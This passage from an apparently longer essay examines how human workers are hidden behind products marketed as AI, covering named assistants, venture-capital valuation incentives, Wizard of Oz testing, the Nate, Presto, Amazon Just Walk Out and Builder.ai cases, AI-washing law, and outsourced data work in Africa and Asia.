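Companies often give an assistant a person's name. The French firm Julie Desk called its assistant Julie, and the New York firm x.ai called its scheduling assistant Amy Ingram, whose initials are AI. When software and several operators all write as Julie, the customer seems to be dealing with one correspondent who is always available. A synthetic voice can have the same effect on the telephone. The name can hide either the operators or the software, depending on whether the customer takes Julie for a program or a secretary. Many of these names are women's, which fits the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's observation, cited by Irani, that Western technologists keep imagining computers as feminine servants.

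Job titles influence a different audience, including employers, officials and sometimes the workers themselves. On Mechanical Turk, the person who paid for the work was a "requester", and a job was a "task". These words suggest a favour or an errand more than employment. Krystal Kauffman began working on the platform in 2015, when an illness required her to work from home, and it became her full-time job. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls that Amazon and its supporters used to argue that the platform was never meant to provide full-time work. The day before it closed, Schlosser (2026) reported in *'Losing a piece of my life'* that workers were expressing nostalgia and anxiety on their online forums, as people losing a job might.

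Some job titles describe the worker as a piece of equipment. Irani retells a story by Stig Hammond, an IT manager who blogged about Mechanical Turk when it opened. A program that sorted his office's incoming email had stopped working and was not worth repairing, so he gave the sorting to a promising junior colleague called Wamique, whom the office began calling the "Human API". Everyone there knew Wamique, so the nickname concealed nothing from them, and Hammond wrote that he felt bad about the assignment. Applying the same joke to thousands of strangers makes it easier to forget that there are people to feel bad for. Workers with such titles can still describe what they actually do, unless a non-disclosure agreement prevents them.

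### The grammar of "the AI does"

Irani does not quote the wording of her Google page, but the writer of such a page has several options. "Our reviewers are checking your link" shows that people are involved. "We are checking your link" is true whether people or software do the checking. "Our system is checking your link" attributes the work to software, and if a reviewer in India is looking at the link, it is false unless the "system" includes her. The three sentences differ only in their subjects, so a copywriter could easily slip from the second to the third.

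The same grammar can leave out an employer. Amazon wrote in its launch notice that "a computer program could ask a human being to perform a task". Programs do send such requests, but a programmer wrote the program and a company decided how much to pay for the task. Amazon's sentence doesn't mention that company, so it doesn't help a worker with a complaint about her pay.

The human work behind a chatbot's translation was mostly done beforehand, so the ordinary phrase "the AI translates" is a fair description of what happens when a customer presses the button. People similarly say that a dishwasher washes the plates, and nobody thinks this wrongs the factory workers who built it. The phrase would not be fair if an operator were correcting each translation.

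Engineers name a product for what they hope it will become, which can mislead customers about what it does now. Around 2009 the robotics company Willow Garage used Mechanical Turk workers to help its "autonomous" robots with housework. Its researchers were open about this, and explained that people could "help us bridge the gap" until software could recognise household objects and plan around them. Careful readers of that explanation would have understood that "autonomous" described the goal. But a customer who sees only the word will think the robot is already autonomous, and a staged demonstration can give the same impression without any words.

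### Why investors care what kind of company it is

Irani gives a financial explanation for much of this. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies in the hope of selling them for far more, so they have to guess what a company will be worth in several years. According to Irani, they routinely value technology companies above labour companies. They expect a technology company to spend heavily at the start and then add customers at little extra cost, while a labour company has to hire more people as it grows. She concludes that hiding the labour is "key to how these start-ups are valued".

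Her best evidence is a remark she heard at an industry panel. The head of a crowdsourcing company asked whether his firm was a labour business or a software business. An investor replied that software "has a higher multiplier in the market", and that he had hoped it was a technology company when he invested. As a rule of thumb, buyers price a company by multiplying a figure such as its annual revenue by a number, the multiplier, that depends on the kind of business.

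Two hypothetical companies sell the same service, and each has $20 million in annual revenue. One does the work with software, and the other relies largely on human operators. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, and gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of revenue.

| | Software firm | Firm with operators |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $20 million |
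| Cost of serving customers | $4 million | $12 million |
| Gross profit | $16 million | $8 million |
| Gross margin | 80% | 40% |
| Multiple of revenue | 10 | 3 |
| Valuation | $200 million | $60 million |

Part of this gap reflects present profit. The software firm's price is 12.5 times its gross profit, and at the same rate the other firm would be worth $100 million. The remaining $40 million of the gap comes from investors' expectations about the future. Suppose revenue doubles at both firms. The software firm might spend $5 million on serving its customers instead of $4 million, so its gross profit rises from $16 million to $35 million. The other firm needs twice as many operators, so its gross profit only doubles, to $16 million.

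Suppose the founder of the second firm persuades investors that software will soon replace the operators. If they accept a multiple of 10, the firm's valuation rises by $140 million with no new customers. To raise $10 million, she would have to give the new investors about 14 per cent of the company at the lower valuation, but less than 5 per cent at the higher one. She therefore has a strong reason to describe the operators as temporary, whether or not she believes it.

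This incentive applies much more to live labour than to past labour. A company pays for a labelled training set once, and the cost is the same however many customers use the product. Companies usually treat such spending as development, so it does not lower the gross margin. An operator who handles each request adds a cost to every sale. This difference would help explain why the platforms in Tubaro and colleagues' survey were more open about trainers than about imitators.

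Irani's panel also shows the limits of her claim. The investor and the company's head discussed the workforce in front of an audience. Irani writes that such companies win over investors by emphasising their automated management and their steady supply of replaceable workers. This plays down the workers and may insult them, but investors still learn that they exist.

### Nineteen months inside a start-up

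The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky saw how investors' demands affected workers at a San Francisco start-up he calls AllDone, where he spent nineteen months from early 2012, first as an intern and then as a manager. *Working Algorithms* (Shestakofsky, 2018) describes a website where people could get quotes from local plumbers, wedding photographers and other service providers. About 20 full-time staff worked in the San Francisco office, according to UC Press' *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*. They relied on some 200 contractors, nearly all in the Philippines, who worked from home for an average of $2.50 an hour.

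A worker in the Philippines opened each customer's request and deleted it if it looked fraudulent, such as one from "Mickey Mouse". Otherwise, the worker read through a list of local businesses and selected the suitable ones. Software then notified those businesses. Customers had no way of knowing that a person had made the match, and might have imagined "some super elegant algorithm", as Shestakofsky puts it in Penn Today's *'Behind the Startup' looks at venture capital and inequality*.

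AllDone had just received its first venture capital when Shestakofsky arrived, and its executives wanted to grow before a competitor did. The firm had four engineers, who spent at least half their time recruiting more engineers. Customers' requests rose by almost 50 per cent in the first quarter of 2012 and by another 75 per cent in the second, to roughly 2.6 times the level of late 2011. Over those six months, the team that matched customers with businesses grew from 30 people to 68, or about 2.3 times. Labour was growing almost as fast as the business, which the investors Irani describes hope to avoid.

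In this practice, which Shestakofsky calls reverse substitution, people take over routine work that software could have done. An executive named Carter listed jobs that AllDone would automate if it had no cheap staff abroad, including the matching. A colleague, Adam, added that the company could already automate its background checks but that it was "just not worth it because Team Philippines is so cheap". Engineers also used the team to test ideas. One wanted to know whether links to Yelp, a review site, would encourage customers to contact a business. He had workers look up 9,000 businesses by hand instead of learning to use Yelp's software tools. The links made no significant difference, so he dropped the idea.

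For one task, AllDone used human workers to make its website look less automated. The company wanted pages full of the phrases that people type into search engines, but search companies used software to detect program-generated text and penalised sites for it. So a team in the Philippines wrote about 50,000 short descriptions a month.

People inside the company spoke openly about the contractors. Martin, one of the founders, told Shestakofsky about them at their first meeting and credited them with half of the "magic". Executives also called them the "human machine", and writing their instructions was called "process engineering", a term that makes managing people sound like building software. Shestakofsky's account doesn't show executives hiding the contractors from investors. The executives gave speed and cost as their reasons for using contractors.

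AllDone therefore supports a slightly different claim from Irani's. Investors helped to cause the human work, but customers may not have known about it simply because nobody had a reason to tell them. "We have to think of venture-backed startups as financial assets," Shestakofsky says in Wesleyan University's *In a new book, alumnus examines venture capital's impact on startups* (2024), and a company that has taken investors' money must put the value of the asset first. His book *Behind the Startup* argues that this demand for growth creates problems that managers solve with low-wage labour. However, AllDone is only one company, and its tasks date from 2012. Software now does many of them cheaply.

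### Whether investors are fooled

An experienced investor can ask to see the software, talk to the engineers and read the wage bill. If most do, the incentive Irani describes for hiding workers from investors disappears. There is some evidence that investors do know about the workers. The blog Kicks Condor quotes a retrospective by people who had developed a scheduling service with human workers. Investors most often asked them, "how long until the humans are gone?" The question implies that those investors knew about the workers, though the quotation is second-hand and concerns only one firm.

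Venture capitalists can also invest before the software works. In *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup* (2024), an interview for ASA SKAT, a group of American sociologists, Shestakofsky explains that they expect nine out of ten of their companies to fail or to bring no meaningful return. Investors who accept those odds can treat a start-up full of human operators as a bet that automation will arrive in time. They know that people do the work now, but the founder still has a strong incentive to be optimistic about when automation will replace them.

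The objection is right about many investors, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Checks can fail. In 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with deceiving investors about its automation. More importantly, an investor who knows about the workers may still gain if others don't know. The man on Irani's panel spoke of the multiplier "in the market", meaning what other people would pay. He already owned part of the company and would one day want to sell his share. A later buyer will usually make checks too, but by then customers and journalists may have spent years describing the company as a software business.

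Recent valuations complicate the idea that investors look down on labour companies. In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies data work to AI companies. The deal valued Scale at roughly $29 billion, or more than 30 times its reported 2024 revenue. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to train models, reached a valuation of $10 billion that October. Both valuations are very high for businesses that depend on paying people. They do not reflect only investors' views of human labour, because Meta was also hiring Scale's chief executive and a boom raises the price of almost anything connected with AI. But neither company had to hide its workers, since its customers wanted human work. The incentive that Irani describes is strongest for a company whose customers believe they are buying software.

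## People standing in for software

A stand-in is a person who performs, secretly or openly, a task that a company says its software performs. The operators who answered email as "Julie" were stand-ins, and so was the chess player inside the Turk. Workers who rank a chatbot's answers during training are not, because the software itself answers the customer. Researchers and start-ups sometimes have good reasons to use stand-ins, so a hidden person doesn't by itself prove fraud.

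### Wizard of Oz testing

Designers can hide a person behind the screen to learn how people will talk to a machine before they spend the money to build it. Participants believe they are using a working system, but a researcher, the "wizard", supplies its replies. *On LLM Wizards* (Fang, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to J. F. Kelley. In his early experiments, the experimenter at first simulated the whole system. Later, language software did part of the job and the experimenter stepped in when needed.

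In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 participants wrote to what they believed was an autonomous customer-service agent about flights, online orders, travel bookings and telephone contracts. Hidden human operators wrote the replies, with instructions to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. They succeeded most clearly when the aim was to leave the customer unhappy. Companies seldom release real customer-service conversations, and the 2,148 collected in this study are meant to help software anticipate customers' emotions.

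Researchers deceive participants because people behave differently towards a machine than towards a person. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) treats this as well established but suggests that the difference may shrink as people get used to capable assistants, which would make the deception less necessary. A researcher interviewed for *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) described faking an occasional machine error so that the participant would have to recover from it. In an experiment on moral decisions, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a hidden assistant played recorded messages in a robotic voice to make the supposed AI more convincing.

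The participants in that experiment learned afterwards that the AI was a simulation. Such debriefing is the main safeguard, though *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) found no standard practice for such studies with robots. It warns that people who leave with a false idea of what a robot can do will expect too much of the next one.

Language models can now play the wizard in place of a hidden researcher. Fang and colleagues first ran 131 conversations between copies of GPT-4, one as the wizard and the other as the participant, and then tested the model as the wizard with human participants. A model costs less than a researcher and can hold many conversations at once.

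### When a stand-in becomes a deception

Suppose a founder wants to sell an app that telephones restaurants and books tables. She invites thirty people to try it, has an assistant secretly make the calls from the next room, and tells them so before they leave. Then she opens the app to the public. Five staff make the calls while two engineers write software to replace them, and both her investors and her customers know this. A year later the software still can't book a table, but she tells a new investor that it completes 95 per cent of bookings alone. People did the same work at every stage, but the trial was a research method, the launch was a temporary business practice, and the statement to the investor was a deception.

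The most important difference between these cases is who knows that people are doing the work. How long the arrangement lasts matters less, since a service that is open about its staff can run for decades, but a founder who calls her staff temporary becomes harder to believe with every year they stay. Claiming that software does the work is false even when the customer pays nothing, but using that claim to raise money also exposes investors to measurable losses and, in the United States, brings the deception under securities law.

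Many start-ups fall somewhere between an honest launch and a lie. The scheduling company x.ai advertised an automated assistant, but Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers were reviewing almost all incoming email. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* quotes Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, as saying that some companies seem to see these hidden workers as "an interim step". This approach can be sensible, because Julie Desk's founders learned what to program by answering requests themselves and could hardly have got the same examples without customers. But a customer who thinks that only software reads her email may write things she wouldn't show a stranger. A researcher would explain the arrangement to her at the end of the session, whereas a start-up may never do so.

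### Nate and the "trade secret"

Nate was a New York shopping app that offered to let people "skip the checkout". When a user tapped "buy" for a pair of trainers on a shop's website, the app would choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it could do this "without human intervention". In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced securities fraud and wire fraud charges against him in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Saniger denies the charges, and everything in the next two paragraphs about what he did and knew is an allegation.

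According to the prosecutors, Nate had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the software never completed purchases consistently. The true automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors, known as "purchasing assistants", placed the orders by hand at a call centre in the Philippines. Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, told employees to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, giving the excuse that the figures were a "trade secret". In late 2021, before the holiday shopping season, he had engineers write bots, a simpler kind of program that he had told investors Nate did not use.

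The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, sued Saniger at the same time. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) describes how one investment fund tried to check his claims. A fund employee made a test purchase, which went through, and then asked how often "a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, or more than 99 per cent on the most important sites. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks later and another $5.4 million the following year. Nate's engineers stood by during demonstrations to finish purchases by hand, and they had a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders needed prompt attention. In June 2021 an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a $34 million funding round, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own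 shares.

If this account is right, it weakens the argument that experienced investors can look after themselves. This investor asked the right question and got a false answer. The test purchase could not help, because an order looks the same whether a person or a program placed it. Delays might have revealed the workers, but the VIP list prevented them. The concealment would also be hard to explain by habit or by the distance between an engineer and a call centre, because Saniger allegedly kept most of his own employees from learning how little the software did. AllDone's executives, by contrast, talked freely about the contractors.

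In June 2022 the news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and that his $250,000 bond lets him live in Spain. The criminal case was still at an early stage in June 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), with pretrial motions due in September and a conference set for 5 November. Placing online orders has since become much easier to automate. In January 2025, three months before the charges, OpenAI released an agent that could fill in a shop's online order form.

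### Presto and the "non-intervention" rate

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice assistant that took orders from drivers at a drive-through. It settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) explains how the first version of Presto's own software, in use from September 2022, handled an order:

1. A driver spoke, and speech recognition turned the words into text.
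2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker, usually in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order in the restaurant's system.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the driver.

The earlier version of Presto's order-taking product needed a human worker for every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but a worker still entered about 70 per cent of them. Meanwhile, Presto told investors in five official filings that the product eliminated "human order taking". It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95 per cent, meaning the share of orders completed without help from the restaurant's own staff. An order typed in entirely by someone in the Philippines could therefore count. Even by this definition, most restaurants had a lower rate. When Presto published fuller numbers in December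 2023, the average across the restaurants using its own software was 85 per cent.

A restaurant manager might reasonably want to know how often his staff have to come to the microphone, but Presto's rate doesn't show an investor whether the company needs more workers each time it sells another unit. Several executives saw the problem. In October 2022 one of them advised against using the phrase "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another complained that Presto was quoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The company corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

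These messages make ignorance hard to believe, at least among the people who wrote and read them. But the SEC also found that Presto had no set process for reviewing its filings and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. The SEC used a provision on misleading statements that requires only negligence, so its order doesn't settle whether anyone meant to deceive. Perhaps nobody at Presto set out to hide the workers, and several people left a misleading phrase in place because changing it was unpleasant and not their job.

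Until September 2022, all of Presto's installed units ran on software from a supplier, Hi Auto, but Presto's filings described the software as "our technology". Presto's executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's software to some extent, but the SEC found that they did not know in detail how much. So a company can wrongly claim that its product needs no workers partly because it has never found out what its supplier's workers do.

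Presto paid no fine. Perera (2025) calls the settlement non-monetary in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, and the SEC wrote that it had considered the company's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares the previous August.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods and leave without paying at a till. Cameras and sensors detect what each person takes, and Amazon sends a receipt. In 2023 The Information reported that more than 1,000 workers in India had trained the system and reviewed some of its sales. An anonymous person who had worked on it said that 1,000 sales needed as many as 700 human reviews. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* dates that figure to mid-2022 and gives the target as 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales.

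The story spread in April 2024, when Amazon began removing Just Walk Out from its American grocery shops. Some articles claimed that people in India watched shoppers live. Amazon replied that its staff label video to improve the software, as staff do for most AI systems, and that they "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told the journalist Jason Del Rey that a person may check the video before the receipt goes out if the software is not confident enough about what a shopper took (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*). He said this applied to "a very small percentage" of the videos but would not give a figure, and that the reported figure of 700 "sounds high" to him. He also said that Amazon had annotated a large share of the early transactions in its bigger shops to train the software, not to produce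 receipts.

Amazon's statement and Kumar's are consistent only because of the word "live". A worker who uses a ten-minute-old recording to decide whether a shopper took one yoghurt or two is not watching live video, but she is standing in for the software because the shopper's bill depends on her decision. If she labels the same clip for training a week later, she is not standing in for it, because the shopper has already paid. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 700 reviews were of each kind. One side of the dispute relies on an anonymous source and the other on an executive with a commercial interest in the product.

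On the evidence available, Just Walk Out looks much less like a fraud than Nate does. The cameras and software existed and did much of the work, and Del Rey had reported on the people behind the scenes before the first shop opened to the public. Shoppers who had not read his article would still have got the impression that no person was involved. Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Just Walk Out tech survives as Amazon calls time on Go*, from January 2026, reports that the system runs in more than 360 locations operated by other companies. This is consistent with Amazon's claim that the share of sales needing review has fallen, but it could also be because reviewers are inexpensive.

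### The 700 engineers who were not pretending

Builder.ai, a London company that built apps for clients, collapsed in 2025. Soon afterwards, a post on X claimed that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. A finance writer shared the claim with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and news sites around the world reported it as fact. The Financial Times later traced it to the X post, whose author described himself as a crypto enthusiast and had no history of reporting.

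Gergely Orosz, a software engineer who writes the widely read newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, also repeated the claim, but withdrew it after speaking to former Builder.ai engineers. His article *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* describes a working product called Natasha. About 15 engineers, most of them in Britain, built its code generator using language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The generator planned a task, wrote tests for it, wrote the code and submitted the result only if the tests passed.

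Builder.ai also sold software development by people. It used between 500 and 1,000 developers from outsourcing companies in Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and India. In 2024 it was working on more than 500 clients' apps. Orosz thinks these developers were the origin of the "700 engineers". The company had not kept them secret. A 2021 advertisement had Natasha promise that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's idea.

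Orosz also asks his readers to imagine running the alleged fraud in 2024. A customer types a request, and a hidden developer needs 10 to 30 minutes to write the code, which is too slow for any customer to mistake for software. So the company offers a bonus for finishing within three minutes and lets the developers use any tools they like. They would all use a language model, so the company could connect the customer directly to the model and save 700 salaries. A hidden person is useful to a company only while people do the task better or more cheaply than software, and by 2024 people no longer had that advantage in writing a few pages of code in a few minutes.

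This reasoning doesn't apply to the company's earlier years, when no such models were on sale. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, The Wall Street Journal reported that it had exaggerated its AI and that human engineers did most of the work. The viral claim was therefore false about Natasha in 2024, but it resembled an older and better-supported complaint. Orosz's sources had a reason to defend the product because they feared the rumour would hurt their careers. Still, he had to admit an error to publish their account, and he supports it with the system's logs and a description of how the system worked.

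Builder.ai's collapse had more to do with its accounts. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its revenue estimates from $220 million to about $55 million for 2024, and from $180 million to about $45 million for 2023. Bloomberg Law's *'Entrepreneur of the Year' Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) reports that the company's founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, lost his post as chief executive as investors grew suspicious. If he or others misled investors about sales, that could be a serious fraud, but not one about who wrote the code. The rumour also hid the work of the engineers who had built the AI. They got no credit because readers came away believing that it did not exist.

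### What the 40 per cent survey can show

Builder.ai's story was easy to believe partly because people had heard that much of the AI industry was fake. The figure they cite most often comes from MMC Ventures, which found no evidence of AI at 40 per cent of European "AI start-ups". MMC did not look for hidden workers or establish that these companies had claimed to use AI. Third-party websites that classify start-ups had given some of them the label.

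The review could also miss companies that did use stand-ins. Presto had real speech recognition, and Julie Desk had software that got most requests right, so a reviewer looking for evidence of AI would have found it at both. Even Nate had data scientists and a licensed AI system. Hidden workers could therefore be common among the other 60 per cent, and the 40 per cent figure is not a reliable upper or lower limit. The figure is also old, and a start-up that wants some AI in its product can now rent a language model within minutes.

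Case studies are better evidence than the survey that the practice exists, because they involve actual people doing a specific task. Williams and Miceli cite research by Maxime Cornet, Clément Le Ludec and Antonio Casilli on workers in Madagascar who watched security-camera footage day and night for a company whose cameras supposedly used AI to spot anything unusual. Other researchers have documented similar work in Syria. These cases can't show how many other companies do the same.

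### What AI-washing law covers

AI washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means making false or exaggerated claims about a product's or company's use of AI. The SEC prosecutes it under fraud laws much older than the technology. Quinn Emanuel compare Nate with Theranos, the blood-testing company that ran most of its samples on other manufacturers' machines while telling investors about its own. Each company allegedly credited its technology with results it was getting by undisclosed means.

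The law allows a company to use stand-ins. The SEC has to show that a statement was false, or that an omission made another statement misleading, and that a reasonable investor would have cared. Under the main fraud rule, which it invokes against Saniger, it must also show that he knew the truth or recklessly disregarded it. An outright denial of human work is easiest to attack under these rules, but Presto's misleading rate shows that an implied denial can be enough. Silence is usually safe if nothing else the company says depends on the missing fact.

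As with the 40 per cent survey, most AI-washing cases do not involve hidden workers. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 over claims about AI that the SEC found false. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company, went to prison for a year and a day in a case over invented results for its fraud-detection software. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) concerns an AI start-up's statements about its revenue, valuation and customer demand.

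Securities law protects people who buy shares. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Nate case extends this protection to private fundraising by start-ups. Nate's customers received their trainers, but call-centre workers may have handled their addresses and billing details, and neither case against Saniger addresses this. American consumers rely instead on the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive advertising. In 2024 it announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", over claims that its software could match a human lawyer.

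Neither kind of law benefits the contractors who placed Nate's orders. The SEC wants Saniger to give up his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of company management. It accuses him of lying to investors, which on its theory did not wrong the contractors. A company could satisfy the SEC by disclosing in its next filing that people in the Philippines place the orders, without raising their pay or changing their hours.

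## Data work: how the people who train AI drop out of the account

Nate's workers placed orders while customers waited. Most data work is done before customers use the product, and a company rarely has to lie for it to go unnoticed. A task goes through several firms on its way to a worker and back, and each firm shares only part of what it knows.

### One ranking task, from developer to worker and back

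Suppose an AI developer wants its chatbot to give better answers about tenancy law. This example is hypothetical, but the arrangement is common.

1. The developer takes 5,000 questions about tenancies and has its model write two answers to each. It sends them to a contractor with a guide to judging them, and agrees a price for each usable ranking.
2. The contractor gives the job a code name, "Elephant", and hands it to a freelance platform that it owns but runs under a different brand.
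3. The platform announces Elephant to thousands of freelancers in a chat group. A law graduate in Johannesburg replies fast enough to get a place. She signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to talk about the work or the client.
4. She reads the guide, compares two answers, picks the better one and explains her choice in a sentence.
5. A reviewer checks some of her choices. The contractor then sends the developer a file in which a number replaces her name.
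6. The developer uses the file to train its model, and a tenant somewhere gets a clearer answer about a deposit.

| | Knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The purpose of the rankings and the price of each one | The graduate's name and what she earns |
| Contractor | The client, the price and the graduate's pay | Whether her choices improved the model |
| Graduate | The questions, the guide and her own pay | The client, the product and the price |
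| Tenant | The chatbot's answer | That anybody ranked its answers |

Only the contractor knows both what the developer pays and what the graduate earns. It profits from the difference, so it has a reason to keep each side from learning the other's figure, even if nobody else in the chain cares about secrecy.

### Subcontractors, code names, brands and NDAs

A developer may need fifty lawyers for three weeks and none afterwards. Recruiting them could take longer than the job itself, so the developer pays a contractor that has them ready. Mindrift, a platform for freelance "AI tutors", says on its website that if a client wants 50 cybersecurity experts, it has already found and vetted them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), an investigation of how such platforms recruit. This is a good reason to use a contractor, but the developer could still ask what the contractor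 pays. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that conditions at outsourcing firms can improve when clients demand it.

Subcontracting can also make it hard to tell who employs a worker. Pidoux and colleagues asked data workers, nearly all of them in Kenya, which companies they had worked for. Of the 68 who answered, 15 named Facebook or its owner Meta, and four of those named no outsourcing firm. The researchers could not confirm whether Meta had employed the four directly. Union members who worked on the study added that some outsourcing firms describe their business only as "call centre services". Their "customer service representatives" may label data and moderate posts as well as answer customers. Because the title leaves out part of the job, anyone looking for data workers will probably miss them.

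The code name in the example comes from a real project. A South African freelancer, whom the Pulitzer Center's reporters call Tasneem, remembers Mindrift announcing "Elephant" on the chat service Discord. Workers who wanted a place had to reply with elephant emojis, and the slow ones missed out. By July 2025 the server had 10,000 members, any of whom could have told a rival company what a client was training its model to do. A code name guards against that, but it also stops workers from deciding whether they want to help the client. In 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Toloka, Mindrift's parent company, had supplied training data for the Russian government's surveillance technology. Toloka now belongs to a Dutch group. A labeller who sees only a code name and a photograph of a street cannot tell whether the work is for surveillance or for a driverless car.

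Some companies that sell AI training data recruit workers under a separate brand. Scale AI recruits as Outlier, Surge AI as DataAnnotation, and Toloka as Mindrift. Companies ordinarily use a second brand to reach a different audience. A physicist might answer an advertisement for an "AI tutor" and ignore one for an annotator, and Toloka does advertise for annotators under another name. As a side effect, a worker who has read bad reports about the parent company may not connect them with the platform she is joining.

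These brands openly advertise for workers whom their clients seldom mention. Between March and July 2025, Mindrift posted more than 5,770 advertisements across 62 countries, using only 238 different job titles. Outlier had over 42,000 advertisements on LinkedIn on one day in May. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who co-wrote the French microtask study, told the Pulitzer Center that investors also see these advertisements and take them as a sign that a company can grow. In his view, AI companies used to "hype the intelligence, hide the humans", and now they exaggerate the quality of the labour while still hiding the amount. Mindrift says it posts each role in many regions because freelancers anywhere can apply. The reporters quote no investor, so Casilli's reading remains unproven.

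NDAs have the strongest business justification. Data workers may see unreleased products, and content moderators see private messages and the detailed rules that spammers would like to evade. But the restrictions can cover more than these secrets. According to *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, threats in some moderators' NDAs can keep them from independent medical care, so they have to rely on doctors approved by their employer. A moderator who can't sleep after months of violent videos could discuss this with a therapist without revealing a trade secret, and a one-line exception for medical care would make clear that this is allowed. Lawyers could have left the exception out from habit as easily as on purpose. The article doesn't quote a contract or estimate how many moderators the problem affects.

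Some clients also discourage freelancers from showing finished work, which they need to win the next job. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh's platform industry. Six had come under pressure to sign NDAs, and nine had received offers of extra money to stay anonymous. Clients had threatened eight with legal action for including past jobs in their portfolios. Offering extra money for anonymity is a deliberate attempt to conceal who did the work. But only 15 of the 34 did data annotation, and many also designed logos or built websites. Rahman and Sultana do not separate the two groups' answers, and a design agency that resells a freelancer's logo as its own is not trying to make AI look autonomous.

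### Pay, education and contracts

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, surveyed data workers in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports the results without sample sizes. About 55 per cent of the Indian workers and up to half of the Kenyan workers had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and many had university degrees. Many of the tasks make little use of what these workers know, but a lack of education among them doesn't explain why the work is hidden.

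Surprisingly, formal employment did not bring higher pay. In India, platform workers earned $3.90 an hour while employees of outsourcing firms earned $2.20, and in Kenya both groups earned $1.10. But these rates don't reflect how unpredictable a platform worker's hours are. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, so Tasneem earns nothing while she refreshes her screen. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who trained recruits for several other platforms, told the Pulitzer Center that most recruits were not paid for their first month's work, and that perhaps ten out of 100 stayed.

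Unlike platform workers, most employees of outsourcing firms had a formal contract, but it gave them limited security. In Kenya, contracts often lasted only as long as one client's project. Over half of the Indian employees had no social security, and many workers in both countries had no paid holiday or sick leave. Women were less likely than men to have a formal contract in India, but more likely in Kenya. Workers averaged more than 40 hours a week. Some moderators had to complete a task every 50 seconds, or 576 in an eight-hour shift.

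Pidoux and colleagues give a more recent but narrower view. Their team included five members of the African Content Moderators Union, who helped write the questionnaire and sent it to their contacts. Of the 81 people who responded, 78 had worked as content moderators and 67 were unemployed. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm that former workers have sued. The researchers call the survey exploratory and do not claim it represents the industry. A union can reach people who would not answer a stranger's questions, but the people it reaches are more likely than others to have a grievance.

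Of 58 survey respondents, 47 had earned salaries in the bands at or below $500 a month, when the Kenyan average was $590. Most still earned more than the ILO's $1.10 an hour, or about $190 for a full-time month. Fifteen of 63 respondents had contracts of under three months, nearly all of them at Sama, and seven had no contract. When asked about problems at work, 52 of 63 chose fear of reprisal for speaking up, and 42 chose strict confidentiality agreements. Others may have signed such agreements without seeing them as a problem, so the number who signed could be higher than 42.

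The same team mapped 17 outsourcing firms and found that those active in Africa operate in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The map draws on company websites and workers' knowledge, so some of the offices on it may do more telephone support than data work. The team needed former employees to identify some of the firms, because companies change their names and disclose little about what they do.

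### When the workers hide themselves

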